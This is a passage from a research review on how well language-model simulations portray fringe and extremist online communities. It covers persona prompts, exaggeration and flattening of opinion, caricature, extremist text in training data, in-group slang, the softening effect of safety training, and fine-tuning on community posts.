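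The largest changes tended to be in the smallest groups. With Qwen, the persona raised agreement with 15 Orthodox Christians from 33% to 37% and lowered agreement with 27 Buddhists from 41% to 38%. With so few people and only one run per question, these changes could easily be due to chance. For the same reason, a researcher could not tell whether a persona made the simulation of the handful of fringe members in a national survey better or worse. Both models are also far weaker than current ones, so the result is a poor guide to what a large model would do with the same personas.

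Telling the model about a person's opinions works better. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a telephone survey from Taiwan's 2024 election. Each prompt gave five demographic facts about a respondent and their answers to 28 questions, and the model predicted their answers to 14 others. Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss kept 84% and 85% of the real standard deviation on average, and Gemma 3 kept 67%. A random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, kept 72% after training on about 960 respondents from the same survey.

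Differences in study design probably explain much of the apparent contradiction with the Singapore result. Two Singaporeans of the same age, religion and job may disagree about almost everything, and a persona made of such facts gives the model no basis for answering differently for them. The Taiwanese prompts included twenty-eight opinions, which can distinguish such people. They also included the whole population's distribution of answers to the questions the model had to predict, which showed that some people choose the extreme options.

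Beating the random forest on spread is also fairly easy, because a method that predicts each person's most likely answer will rarely predict an unusual one. The random forest was more accurate about individuals, with 58% exact matches, compared with 52% for the best language model and 47% for giving everyone the most common answer.

The average also hides large differences between questions. The three models kept only 32% to 46% of the real spread on the question probably closest to extremism in the set, which was whether it would be good to have a strong leader who need not bother with parliament or elections. Two of them produced more spread than the real respondents on whether Taiwan should become independent or unify with China. But the three models matched only 23% of individual answers to that question on average, so some of the variety was assigned to the wrong people.

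For a fringe community, this method needs dozens of answers from each member and the totals for the whole group, which researchers seldom have. Ku and colleagues' results do suggest that it is worth collecting members' actual opinions, even a few, before writing more biographical detail.

### German parties as a test

The best available test on small and politically extreme groups comes from Germany, where surveys identify supporters of the far-right AfD and the left-wing Die Linke, and elections show how many people vote for each. The test is indirect because the AfD is not fringe (it won about a fifth of the vote in February 2025) and most of its voters do not belong to an extremist community.

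In the earliest of these simulations, described by Li and colleagues, Leah von der Heyde, Anna-Carolina Haensch and Alexander Wenz gave GPT-3.5 personas based on 1,905 respondents to a survey about the 2017 election. Each persona had 13 facts, including the person's ideology and the party they identified with, and the model had to predict how that person voted. Its predictions were better than chance but leaned left, with too many votes for the Greens and Die Linke, and they were less accurate for right-wing voters.

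Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions*, found a similar pattern with a question that wasn't about voting. They had Llama 2 answer as each respondent in ten rounds of a survey between 2019 and 2021, naming the most important problem facing Germany, and sorted the answers into 16 topics. Groups whose members give varied answers are generally harder to match, but even allowing for this, the model did better than expected on supporters of the Greens and Die Linke and worse on supporters of the AfD.

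Ma and colleagues also found that in spring 2020, when Covid-19 arrived, 92% of the simulated answers were about health policy. The variety in the real answers was equivalent to an even split among four topics, compared with only one and a half for the simulated answers. A sudden event therefore nearly eliminated minority concerns from the simulation.

Ma and colleagues also found that the simulation exaggerated the differences between supporters of different parties when the persona gave only the respondent's party. They measured how strongly a person's party was related to the topic they named, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (completely determined). The figure was 0.16 in the real survey, 0.17 when the persona gave all six facts about the respondent, and 0.35 when it gave only the party. A simulation built on "You are a member of an incel forum" may exaggerate in the same way, because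 that persona also gives only a group membership.

Jiang and colleagues took a different approach to the 2025 election, adjusting GPT-4o's vote share for each party by a separate factor based on past results. Such a forecast can get a party's total right even if the simulated voters are nothing like the real ones, because its accuracy may come mostly from the past results. The American version of the method averages simulated and past results, with 82% of the weight on past results. An accurate total for the AfD would therefore be weak evidence that GPT-4o can simulate AfD voters.

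The method is also hard to apply to a fringe community, which has no past elections to learn from. Even the BSW, a German party formed in 2024, had no earlier federal result. And if the model leaves out a group entirely, such as supporters of terrorism, multiplication cannot restore it, because any multiple of zero is zero.

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) studies voting advice rather than simulated voters. Atkinson and Saproza gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the opinions of 6,022 German voters on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate change, along with how much each issue mattered to them, and asked which party each person should vote for. Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of them, while just under 15% said they had voted for it.

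Much of that difference may not come from the model. Votes depend on more than three issues, some people who agree with the AfD are put off by its reputation, and some AfD voters may hide their choice from interviewers. Atkinson and Saproza therefore compared the model with a simple formula based on the same opinions and experts' ratings of the parties. The formula matched about 20% of the voters with the AfD and 5% with Die Linke. Gemini recommended Die Linke to fewer than 2%.

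Gemini agreed with the formula for just under 70% of the voters. When they differed, Gemini usually chose another party on the same side of politics. Most of its extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the pro-business FDP, and it recommended the centre-left SPD to most of the people whom the formula had matched with Die Linke. Atkinson and Saproza could not establish why. They suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training data, or that Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts. A simulation that made the same mistakes would count many ordinary conservatives as far-right voters and leave almost no one on the far left. But a model asked to predict someone's vote, rather than recommend a party, may also take habit and stigma into account.

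GPT-3.5 gave Die Linke too many votes, while Gemini hardly recommended the party, so researchers cannot assume that a standard correction for left-wing bias will work. The two results do not show that newer models lean the other way, because the models, elections and tasks all differ. Researchers can find such errors for German parties by checking official results and expert ratings, but if a forum has neither, they would not know whether the simulation had too many extremists or too few.

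## What happens when a model is told to hold extreme beliefs?

If a simulated survey leaves out people with extreme beliefs, a researcher can add them by listing a community's beliefs in the prompt or including posts in which members express them. But the simulated members may be caricatures who hold every belief the community is known for and mention those beliefs at every opportunity.

### Conspiracy beliefs in a questionnaire

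Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, combined four psychological questionnaires into 126 items about conspiracies. Apart from a few about UFOs, the items describe a general outlook in which nothing happens by coincidence, secret groups hold power, science is not to be trusted, and the public never learns the truth. The researchers gave the items one at a time to four open-weight models, which anyone can download: Google's Gemma 3, a copy of Gemma 3 without its safeguards, Alibaba's Qwen3, and Mistral Small. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

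With no persona in the prompt, average agreement ranged from 2.2 for the UFO items to 3.8 for the items about hidden truths. Corso and colleagues could compare the models with people on five of the items, using averages from a 2013 study.

| Statement (paraphrased) | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The public never hears about many important events | 4.10 | 3.9 |
| Politicians usually hide their real motives | 4.05 | 3.9 |
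| Secret organisations strongly influence politics | 3.62 | 3.0 |
| Secret activities often link events that seem unconnected | 2.88 | 3.8 |
| The government keeps a close watch on everyone | 2.56 | 3.0 |

People agreed much more that politicians hide their motives, which is ordinary cynicism, than that secret activities link unrelated events. The difference was about 1.2 points for people and 0.1 for the models, even though their average scores over all five statements were close (3.44 for people and 3.52 for the models).

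This evidence is thin because it covers five items out of 126 and the human sample is more than a decade old. The models' figures are also the same for the first two statements, and the same for the two about secret organisations and surveillance. They are therefore probably averages for a whole theme, compared with people's answers to single questions.

A newer experiment on hidden links had a similar result. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people and nine models to read two ambiguous stories, one of them about a burst of emails before a promotion decision, and rate how connected the events were from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". People's ratings averaged 4.34 and the models' averaged 5.37, with GPT-5.2 at 6.24. When the story contained evidence against a connection, GPT-5.2's rating fell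 to 2.55, so it had not simply been choosing high numbers. Neither experiment's human comparison involved a persona, so some models apparently infer hidden connections too readily even before anyone asks them to play a conspiracy believer.

Corso and colleagues next added 160 demographic personas. The average answers moved towards 3, the neutral midpoint, which meant more agreement with claims a model had rejected. The averages do not show whether each persona became neutral or the personas split into believers and sceptics. Personas who were older, poorer, non-white or Republican agreed somewhat more. The effect of age contradicts research on people, which either links conspiracy belief to youth or finds no effect.

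Finally, the prompt listed conspiracy beliefs from one theme, and the models answered items from the same theme or another. Average agreement rose above 4.5 in all five themes, including UFOs. Answers to oddball control questions unrelated to conspiracies hardly changed, so the models had not started agreeing with everything.

No real believers answered the same items, so the study cannot show that 4.5 is too high for them. A second set of control questions provides better evidence of an error. These questions covered open-minded thinking, such as considering other opinions and taking contrary evidence seriously. People who believe more in conspiracies tend to score lower on such questions, but the models' scores rose slightly when the prompt contained conspiracy beliefs.

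As in the simulated surveys, the error is in the combination of answers. Each may be plausible on its own, but few real people would give them together. Corso and colleagues suggest that the models associate conspiracy belief with a liking for alternative explanations, and therefore with an open mind. The rise was small and each prompt ran only once, so a slight general increase in agreement might also explain it. If the error is real, simulated believers would be too willing to listen, which would mislead anyone who used them to test counter-arguments.

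### Real users and their simulated replies

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) had models write posts instead of filling in questionnaires. It simulated 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 American presidential election on X and had each posted at least 50 times. A model playing each person replied to the posts that person had replied to, so every simulated reply could be compared with a real one. The study used six models, a larger and a smaller one from each of Google, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

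One version of the prompt gave only a score for the user's political leaning. The other gave the username, profile text and 30 past posts, but did not state the leaning. A classifier then labelled each reply as pro-Republican, pro-Democratic or neutral.

When the larger DeepSeek model had only a user's leaning score, about 45% of its replies for Republican users were pro-Republican. When it also had the user's past posts, 95% were. For users the study classed as neutral, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13% when past posts were added.

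In both cases DeepSeek had almost stopped writing neutral replies, even though the first change looks like an improvement and the second like a failure. Across all users in the study, 48% of the real replies were neutral, compared with 54% of DeepSeek's replies with the leaning score and under 8% with the past posts. Real partisans often reply without openly supporting a side, but DeepSeek hardly ever did so when it had more information about them.

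The classifier may account for part of the gap. It labels a reply neutral unless the reply explicitly supports a party or candidate, so it probably misses some replies that take sides through sarcasm or hints.

Toxicity also rose. A widely used scoring tool rated about 5% of the real replies as toxic. The models wrote few toxic replies when given only a leaning score but more when given past posts, and both Google models then exceeded the human rate. Nudo and colleagues also ranked each reply by toxicity against the 30 posts in its prompt. If a model matched its user, its replies would rank in the middle on average. Most models' replies ranked higher, and the smaller Google model's replies were often at least as toxic as the most toxic of the 30 posts.

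Past posts did improve some measures, generally bringing the variety of the models' vocabulary closer to that of real users. The share of neutral replies from the larger Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also rose from 30% to 36%, closer to the real share, though the model became too toxic. Results for hashtags and emojis were mixed. Among real pro-Democratic replies, 4% contained a hashtag and 13% an emoji. With past posts, the share of DeepSeek's pro-Democratic replies containing a hashtag fell from 83% to 71%, still far too high, while the share containing an emoji rose from 39% to 66%.

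### Why more information can make a portrait less realistic

Suppose an incel forum member's last 30 posts include 18 complaints about women and 12 remarks about games, work or the weather. A faithful simulation would complain about women in about 60% of new posts. But a model may infer from the 30 posts that their writer is an "angry incel" and make every new post fit that type. Each post would then sound like the member and be consistent with the others. Together, though, they would be unrealistic, because 40% of the member's real posts are about something else.

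Variety is also lost when a model always gives a group's most common answer, but here it is lost within one person. The instructions may contribute, because Nudo and colleagues' prompts asked the model to reply according to the profile, and real users receive no such instruction. The past posts also came from a collection about the election, so the model saw little of what these people say about other subjects. Nudo and colleagues blame training, which they think favours slogans and partisan labels because these help predict the surrounding text, but they did not test this.

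Detailed profiles had a similar effect in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026), a study of false claims, including one that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. The study used three surveys of 1,571 people in the United States and South Korea. The prompts described each person's background, attitudes, media habits and social contacts, and the models predicted whether that person would believe each claim and be willing to share it.

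The correlation between believing a claim and sharing it ranged from 0.34 to 0.61 across surveys of real people, and from 0.74 to 0.96 among simulated people. Some people share claims they doubt, to amuse or provoke others, and some keep quiet about claims they believe. Simulated people did this much less often. The profiles explained 4% to 23% of the variation in real answers, compared with 58% to 87% in simulated ones. The models relied heavily on attitudes such as trust in science and gave almost no weight to social contacts, although these helped to predict what real people believed and shared.

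These were ordinary survey respondents, but the claims were the kind that circulate in conspiracy communities. A simulated community with the same fault would have too few trolls and too few silent believers.

### How members can become both alike and extreme

Flattening and exaggeration often occur together. Suppose ten members of a forum rate their hostility to outsiders from 1 to 5. Their real answers are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, with an average of 3.2. The simulated answers are eight 4s and two 5s, with an average of 4.2. The simulated members are more alike than the real ones, and their average is closer to the stereotype. A moderator who counted only the most hostile members would notice nothing wrong, because both sets have two 5s. But the simulation omits the mild members, who might have accepted a new rule.

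The same prompt can cause both errors. A group's description usually consists of what sets it apart from everyone else. If the prompt gives every persona that description without specifying how the individual differs from it, each persona gets the distinctive traits at full strength.

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) measured both errors in simulated American partisans. With GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model that they tested in October 2026, the standard deviation of opinion within each party was 41% of the real figure, and the gap between the parties was 2.23 times the real one. Suppose the average Democrat and the average Republican really differ on some question by one within-party standard deviation. If opinions in both parties follow bell curves, the curves overlap by about 62%. In the simulation, the averages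 would be 5.4 within-party standard deviations apart (2.23 ÷ 0.41) and the curves would overlap by less than 1%, so there would be almost no Democrats who think like Republicans or Republicans who think like Democrats.

The personas' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were also 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. GPT-6.1-Sol answered all the questions for a persona at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. Two smaller models, which answered one question at a time, made the same errors, though less severely.

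Simple remedies mostly did not work well. With one of the smaller models, Bang and colleagues tried more random sampling, instructions to be diverse and invented life stories. These weakened the excessive correlations mainly by making each persona's answers erratic. Between two rounds of the survey, the personas' consistency fell to 33% to 59% of that of real people who answered twice, ten days apart. It worked better to give each persona a fixed level of interest in politics, fixed values and, in many cases, fixed disagreements with its own party. The method also adjusts the answers to match real totals, which are not available for a fringe forum. But its main idea, that differences between members need to be lasting traits rather than extra randomness, should still apply.

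Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation among simulated Americans. This percentage rises when groups move apart or when the members of each group become more alike, so it reflects both errors. Of the four models they tested, the more capable ones did no better than the smallest.

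Exaggeration can also make a simulated group less hostile than the real one. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, gave simulated voters the same balanced policy briefings that real voters had read before a debate. The real voters became slightly less hostile to the other party. GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile, while those of three other models became less hostile by five to seven times as much as the real voters. A researcher who knows that models exaggerate therefore still cannot predict whether a simulated forum will be too hostile or too mild.

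### Caricature and the outsider's view

Concern about caricature is older than these measurements. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) defined a caricature as a portrait that makes its subject recognisable by exaggerating its distinctive features. A portrait can be recognisable without being a caricature, since real conservatives and liberals do answer some questions differently.

The test for caricature had two steps. First, GPT-4 wrote comments on a topic, such as computers, as an unspecified person and then as a member of some group. If a classifier could not tell the two sets of comments apart, there was no caricature. If it could, a second measure scored the group's comments from 0 (like an ordinary comment on the topic) to 1 (like what GPT-4 wrote for that group when given no topic). When asked about computers, for example, a simulated nonbinary person wrote mainly about identity.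 In the simulated forum posts, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest scores. General topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, which suggests that a moderator would get less caricature by asking about a particular rule than about moderation in general.

The test needs no text from real members, which makes it useful where ground truth is scarce. This is also its main weakness when applied to extremists. A simulated incel who turned a discussion of cars into a complaint about women would score as a caricature, but real members of some forums may do the same. The simulation has to be compared with their posts to tell whether it exaggerates.

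*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 human participants, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined a member would. For several groups, including nonbinary people and people with impaired vision, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The models' answers also varied less than people's for nearly every group.

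Wang and colleagues attribute the misportrayal to how rarely people identify themselves when they write online. When a text does name a group, its author may well be an outsider. They suspect that the problem is worst for groups that outsiders discuss more than members do. Notorious extremist groups are probably among these.

One of their partial remedies was to imply an identity instead of naming it. For example, using names typical of Black Americans often produced answers closer to members' own accounts than using the label "Black" did. But Nudo and colleagues' agents with past posts still exaggerated, even though they had no explicit label for the user's leaning. Avoiding the group's name may therefore reduce outsiders' clichés, but it does not stop a model from overemphasizing the most conspicuous trait in the material it receives.

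### Do the findings apply to extremists?

Almost everyone in these studies was an ordinary partisan, a survey respondent or a member of a demographic group. Extremists might be easier to portray because they are closer to their stereotype. A simulation in which 95% of posts attacked outsiders would be nearly right for a neo-Nazi forum if the real figure were 90%, but badly wrong for users of X, about half of whose replies were neutral. And if a forum's real members averaged 4.8 on a five-point scale of hostility, a simulation could exaggerate that average by at most 0.2 points.

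This objection is right about the size of the errors. The jump from 45% to 95% and the doubled gap between the parties don't show how large the errors would be for an extremist forum. Safety training may also make simulated extremists milder than real ones, which would hide exaggeration or even reverse it.

The objection is weaker for the links between beliefs, and between beliefs and behaviour. Even if every member of a forum hates the same out-group, they may disagree about violence, leaders and conspiracy theories, and most of them have other things to talk about. The studies repeatedly found that models overstate such links, whether between belief in conspiracy theories and open-mindedness, between believing something and sharing it, or between views on climate policy and on veterans' care. Models probably do the same when they simulate extremists, since outsiders know these groups mainly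 for one belief. But this remains an inference, because none of the studies compared a simulated extremist community with its real members.

A researcher with an archive of a forum's posts could test part of it. The simplest check is to count how many real posts have nothing to do with the shared grievance and see whether the simulated members ever write posts like that.

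## Do training data and safety training limit what a model can portray?

A simulated extremist can be unrealistic because the model never learned how such people write, or because later training taught it not to write that way. Adding a forum's real posts to the prompt may improve the simulation in the first case, but it may do little in the second.

### Extremist text in the training data

Most developers do not publish their training data, so *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) examined Dolma, an open collection of about 3 trillion tokens of English text. Four language models searched a random sample of 200,000 documents for extremist speech, using definitions by the UK government, Berger and the terrorism researcher Alex Schmid. GPT-4o mini then rechecked every document they flagged. With all three definitions combined, Google's Gemma 4 flagged 390 documents, and GPT-4o mini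 confirmed 217 of them.

Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 documents that had passed both steps. Nine contained right-wing extremist narratives, and two of those called for violence. One was left-wing extremist, and six were hate speech without an extremist narrative. The other 14 were mostly news reports, angry partisan writing and political discussions from outside Europe and North America that were hard to judge without context.

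If about half of the confirmed documents are extremist or hateful, the sample contains roughly 100 of them, or 1 in 2,000. Dolma has about 5 billion documents excluding code, so the same rate would mean 2.5 million such documents. Nikolaev and Mattheis claim only "hundreds of thousands", which would hold even if that figure were ten times too high. They also call their estimate a lower bound because they could not recheck the documents that the models had rejected.

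They also warn of high sampling error, and the small number of documents Mattheis read adds to it. A result of 16 out of 30 is compatible with a true share between 36% and 70%, or about 80 to 150 documents in the sample.

Even the cautious figure suggests that a model trained on Dolma has processed a lot of right-wing extremist writing. Other models probably have too, since most of Dolma comes from web collections that many developers use. Jihadist writing may be much rarer. None of the 30 documents was jihadist, and only one was a news story about jihadist terrorists. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that websites remove jihadist material more strictly because official lists of banned organisations focus on it. But only ten of the documents were extremist, and even if a quarter of all extremist documents were jihadist, a random ten would include none about 6% of the time.

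A model's portrayal of a jihadist might therefore be based more on writing by journalists and researchers, and less on writing by real members, than its portrayal of a white nationalist is. Testing this would also require counting the documents written about each group, which this study did not do. The study also did not look for non-extremist fringe communities, such as pro-anorexia circles.

### In-group vocabulary

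A model may have processed a community's posts without learning what they mean. Members of extremist groups invent words and give old ones new meanings, partly to mislead outsiders and partly to show that they belong. To test how well models understand this language, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, collected 19.4 million posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and the incel forum Incels.is. For each forum, an expert in its rhetoric reviewed 3,050 candidate words, accepting 1,401 as in-group language on Incels.is and 399 on Stormfront.

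Seven models from 2024 had to decide whether a given word was in-group language (classification) and find such words in a post (retrieval). The strongest, Llama 3.3, also had to define the words (decoding).

| Measure | Incels.is | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, best model (F1) | 80.0% | 64.4% |
| Classification, answering "yes" to every word (F1) | 63% | 23% |
| Correct definitions, with ten example posts | 90.3% | 73.5% |

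F1 combines precision (P), the share of the words a model flags that are in-group language, with recall (R), the share of in-group words that it flags. The formula is 2PR ÷ (P + R). The second row, calculated from the experts' totals, shows why the two forums' classification scores are hard to compare. Nearly half of the Incels.is candidates were in-group words, so a program that labelled every candidate as in-group would score 63%. Llama 3.3 had the best score on both forums, but it beat that program by much more on Stormfront.

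Many incel words are also easy to spot because members build them from the same few parts, such as the ending "-cel". Without 570 such words, the best Incels.is score fell to 71.0%. Retrieval scores followed much the same pattern as classification scores.

Context greatly improved decoding. Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of the Incels.is words when the prompt explained only what in-group language is, and 90.3% when it had full instructions and ten posts containing the word. On Stormfront, one example post helped a lot, but ten helped little more. De Kock and colleagues think this is because Stormfront relies more on acronyms and symbols, which readers often cannot work out from context. For instance, Llama 3.3 interpreted an acronym for a Ku Klux Klan slogan about loyalty as advice about loyalty and safety.

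Some mistakes made a post sound much milder. Llama 3.3 translated one forum's word for suicide as forming a romantic relationship, and the same forum's phrase for the mass murder of women as extreme distress or rage. A simulated member who misused these words this way would seem less disturbing than a real one, even if safety training had no effect.

De Kock and colleagues also tested whether further training on forum posts helps XLM-T, a smaller model that labels text instead of writing it, recognise extremism. The training improved its ratings of how radical other texts were, with the largest gain raising its F1 score from 56.9% to 62.1%. For ratings of how urgently a text called for intervention, the largest gain was from 64.6% to 69.0%. Most of these texts were jihadist or from the alt-right, so posts from one extremist community can help a model recognise extremism in another.

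Only one expert judged each forum's words in the study, and newer models may interpret more of them correctly. The study also tested whether models can interpret the language, not whether they can write it. A model that defines a word correctly may still use it ten times as often as members do. Incel slang also changes quickly, so a model will miss words that members coined after its training ended.

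### How safety training changes a portrayal

In a few cases, the models in de Kock and colleagues' study refused to define a word because they classed it as hate speech. Refusal is the most visible effect of safety training, but a model can also comply and give a milder answer than the person it is simulating would have given.

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) compared base models, which have had only the initial training, with versions later trained to follow instructions. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B tended to answer toxic prompts with toxic text. In the later versions, the probability of toxicity fell by more than 30% in some cases, but they still produced some toxic text. The comparison does not isolate the effect of safety training, because the later versions were trained both to follow instructions and to avoid harmful output.

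This later training can also make models too agreeable. According to the review *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, simulated people often avoid partisan conflict and move towards a polite consensus. In a simulated incel forum, members might reconcile in arguments that real members would escalate.

Refusals distort the results even if the researcher discards the refused replies. Suppose 80 of a forum's 200 members would write a hateful reply to a news story. The model refuses to answer for 40 of them and simulates everyone else correctly. Among the 160 replies that remain, 40 are hateful, so the forum appears to be 25% hateful when the true figure is 40%. Simulating more people would not correct the error, because the refusals remove only hostile members. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (Huang, 2026) reports a pilot in which refusals reversed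 the pattern of sharing, so that simulated users spread harmless posts widely and hateful ones hardly at all.

If the model instead turned those 40 hateful replies into ordinary complaints, the researcher would have all 200 replies, 20% of them hateful. This estimate would be further from the truth than the one with refusals, and there would be no missing replies to alert the researcher.

### Playing villains

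In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models play immoral characters. Their benchmark, Moral RolePlay, uses 800 fictional characters, divided equally among four moral levels. For example, Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables* is a moral paragon, and Joffrey Baratheon from *Game of Thrones* is a villain. Each model received a character's profile and a scene to continue in that character's voice.

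Language models acted as judges. They looked for moments when the portrayal did not fit the character and gave each one a penalty from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

D is the sum of the penalties, Dₘ is the largest single penalty, and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks ten times and receives penalties of 2 and 3 would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 1.5, or 3.7.

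| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Self-serving | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Scores fell most, by 0.43 points, between flawed but good characters and self-serving ones. They fell only another 0.09 between self-serving characters and villains, so selfishness seems to cause most of the difficulty. Letting the models reason before they answered did not help with villains.

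Models drew larger penalties for portraying hypocritical, deceitful or selfish villains than for portraying cruel ones. In one scene from a fantasy novel, a scheming queen tries to talk her way into a rival king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the encounter into a shouting match with insults and physical threats, while GLM-4.6, the model with the highest villain score, kept it a battle of wits. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more than it discourages general aggression.

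The evidence that safety training makes models worse at playing villains is weak, because the study did not compare the same model with and without it. The study points out that Claude models, which it describes as strongly safety-trained, did poorly as villains despite ranking near the top as general chatbots. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max did worse than any Claude model. Some traits also seem to be hard to portray for reasons unrelated to morality. Loyalty in moral paragons drew a larger average penalty (3.43) than cruelty in villains (3.33).

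The scoring rule is another weakness, because speaking four more times adds 0.6 points, slightly more than the entire gap between paragons and villains. The comparison is fair only if characters at all four levels speak about equally often. The judges may also have the same trouble with deceit as the models they judge. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may play villains better.

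It is also unclear how far the results apply to extremists. Many extremists see themselves as loyal defenders of their group, and an ordinary forum member may have little in common with a scheming queen. The results are probably most relevant to recruiters, who may befriend people and hide their aims. If a model portrays a recruiter as openly aggressive, staff who train with the simulation could learn to watch for threats and overlook friendly messages, though Moral RolePlay did not test this.

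### Uneven safeguards

Other studies found little resistance to extreme roles. The models Corso and colleagues tested readily adopted conspiracy beliefs listed in the prompt. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, played assigned extremists without any refusals or disclaimers. However, "extremist" in that experiment meant only someone who never moves from an extreme position.

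These findings are compatible with the trouble models have playing villains. A model can express an extreme opinion on a questionnaire just by choosing a number, but to play a manipulative person it has to keep up a deception through a whole conversation. A simulated extremist could therefore express realistic opinions and still behave unrealistically towards other people, which a researcher who checked only the opinions would miss.

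The amount of softening also depends on the prompt. Nudo and colleagues found that adding a user's past posts to the prompt can turn too little toxicity into too much. A researcher therefore cannot measure the softening once and apply the same correction to every simulation.

Even if a model's safeguards let it play an extremist, the portrayal may be too mild, and readers may not notice. The "Fluency Fallacy" review warns that researchers may mistake the politeness of safety-trained models for realistic social behaviour. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often overlook differences in language and emotion between human and AI text that a program can detect.

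Pagan and colleagues had nine models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained a classifier to tell the generated replies from real ones. Toxicity was among the most useful clues on all three platforms. The methods that made the replies harder to detect also made them less similar in meaning to what the real users had written. The study simulated ordinary users, but a simulated extremist could likewise sound more authentic while saying something the real person would not have said.

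It is safer to compare the simulation with real posts for the features that safety training is most likely to change, such as insults, threats and deception. Researchers should also report how many requests the model refused and which members those requests concerned. If most refusals involve the most hostile members, the remaining answers describe a milder group than the real one.

### Models without safeguards

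Some researchers use models with their safeguards removed. This avoids most refusals, but the simulation can still be wrong. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), such models struggled to reproduce hostility in political discussions. Real users in every political coalition were about equally toxic towards their own side, but the simulated users' toxicity towards their own side varied by coalition. A simulated extremist forum with this fault might misrepresent how often members attack one another.

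*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) used a model without safeguards to simulate the technology section of Voat, a Reddit-like site with many alt-right users. The section is closer to a fringe community than most of the groups in other studies, although users there mainly discussed technology. The study compared 30 runs of the simulation with 30 month-long periods of real activity, scoring each text for toxicity from 0 to 1.

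Average toxicity was 0.143 in the simulation and 0.119 on the real forum. Simulated opening posts were nearly four times as toxic as real ones (0.116 compared with 0.031), while simulated comments were less toxic than real ones (0.161 compared with about 0.20). On the real forum, people mostly opened discussions calmly and became hostile in the replies.

The descriptions of the members affected toxicity, as did the missing safeguards. In a shorter test, replacing the personas with neutral ones cut average toxicity by 47%. The overall average also hid most of the error, because the simulated opening posts were too toxic and the comments were not toxic enough, which partly cancelled out. A moderator who relied on this simulation might screen opening posts for abuse when most of the real abuse was in the comments.

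## Does training on a community's own posts help?

Most of the simulations described so far relied on prompts, so the model had only a description of the community, perhaps a few posts, and its original training to work from. Fine-tuning on the community's posts gives it far more first-hand text. This might correct its misreadings of slang, restore some of the hostility that safety training removed, and replace outsiders' stereotypes with members' own words. It may also cause the model to express opinions that no member ever expressed.

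### What the training changes

Fine-tuning repeats the original training on a narrower body of text, so the model becomes more likely to produce the community's usual words and opinions even when the prompt does not mention the community.

*CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 on tweets by Republicans and another on tweets by Democrats. It then compared how the two models continued "Dr. Fauci is a", referring to Anthony Fauci, a leading US government adviser on Covid-19. The Democratic model gave "hero" a probability of 10.4%. The Republican model's most probable word was "liar", at 3.0%, although "hero" was third, at 2.1%.

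The training rewards the model only for predicting posts. A model that learned perfectly would write posts like those in the archive, which over-represents the most active members and leaves out everyone who only reads.

### From CommunityLM to Community-Cross-Instruct

CommunityLM trained two GPT-2 models, each on about 4.8 million tweets from one party's supporters. Each model completed 1,000 sentences about each of 30 people and groups, and a classifier scored how favourable the sentences were. The scores predicted which party's supporters rated each person or group more highly in a national survey. GPT-2 could continue a tweet but could not reliably answer a multiple-choice question, so later researchers trained models that follow instructions. In *Community-Cross-Instruct*, He, Chu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o read posts from eight Reddit forums and write open-ended and multiple-choice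 questions, with the answer each forum would give. They trained Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 on the open-ended questions and tested them on the multiple-choice ones. Five of the forums were political and three were about diet, including r/EDAnonymous, a support forum for people with eating disorders.

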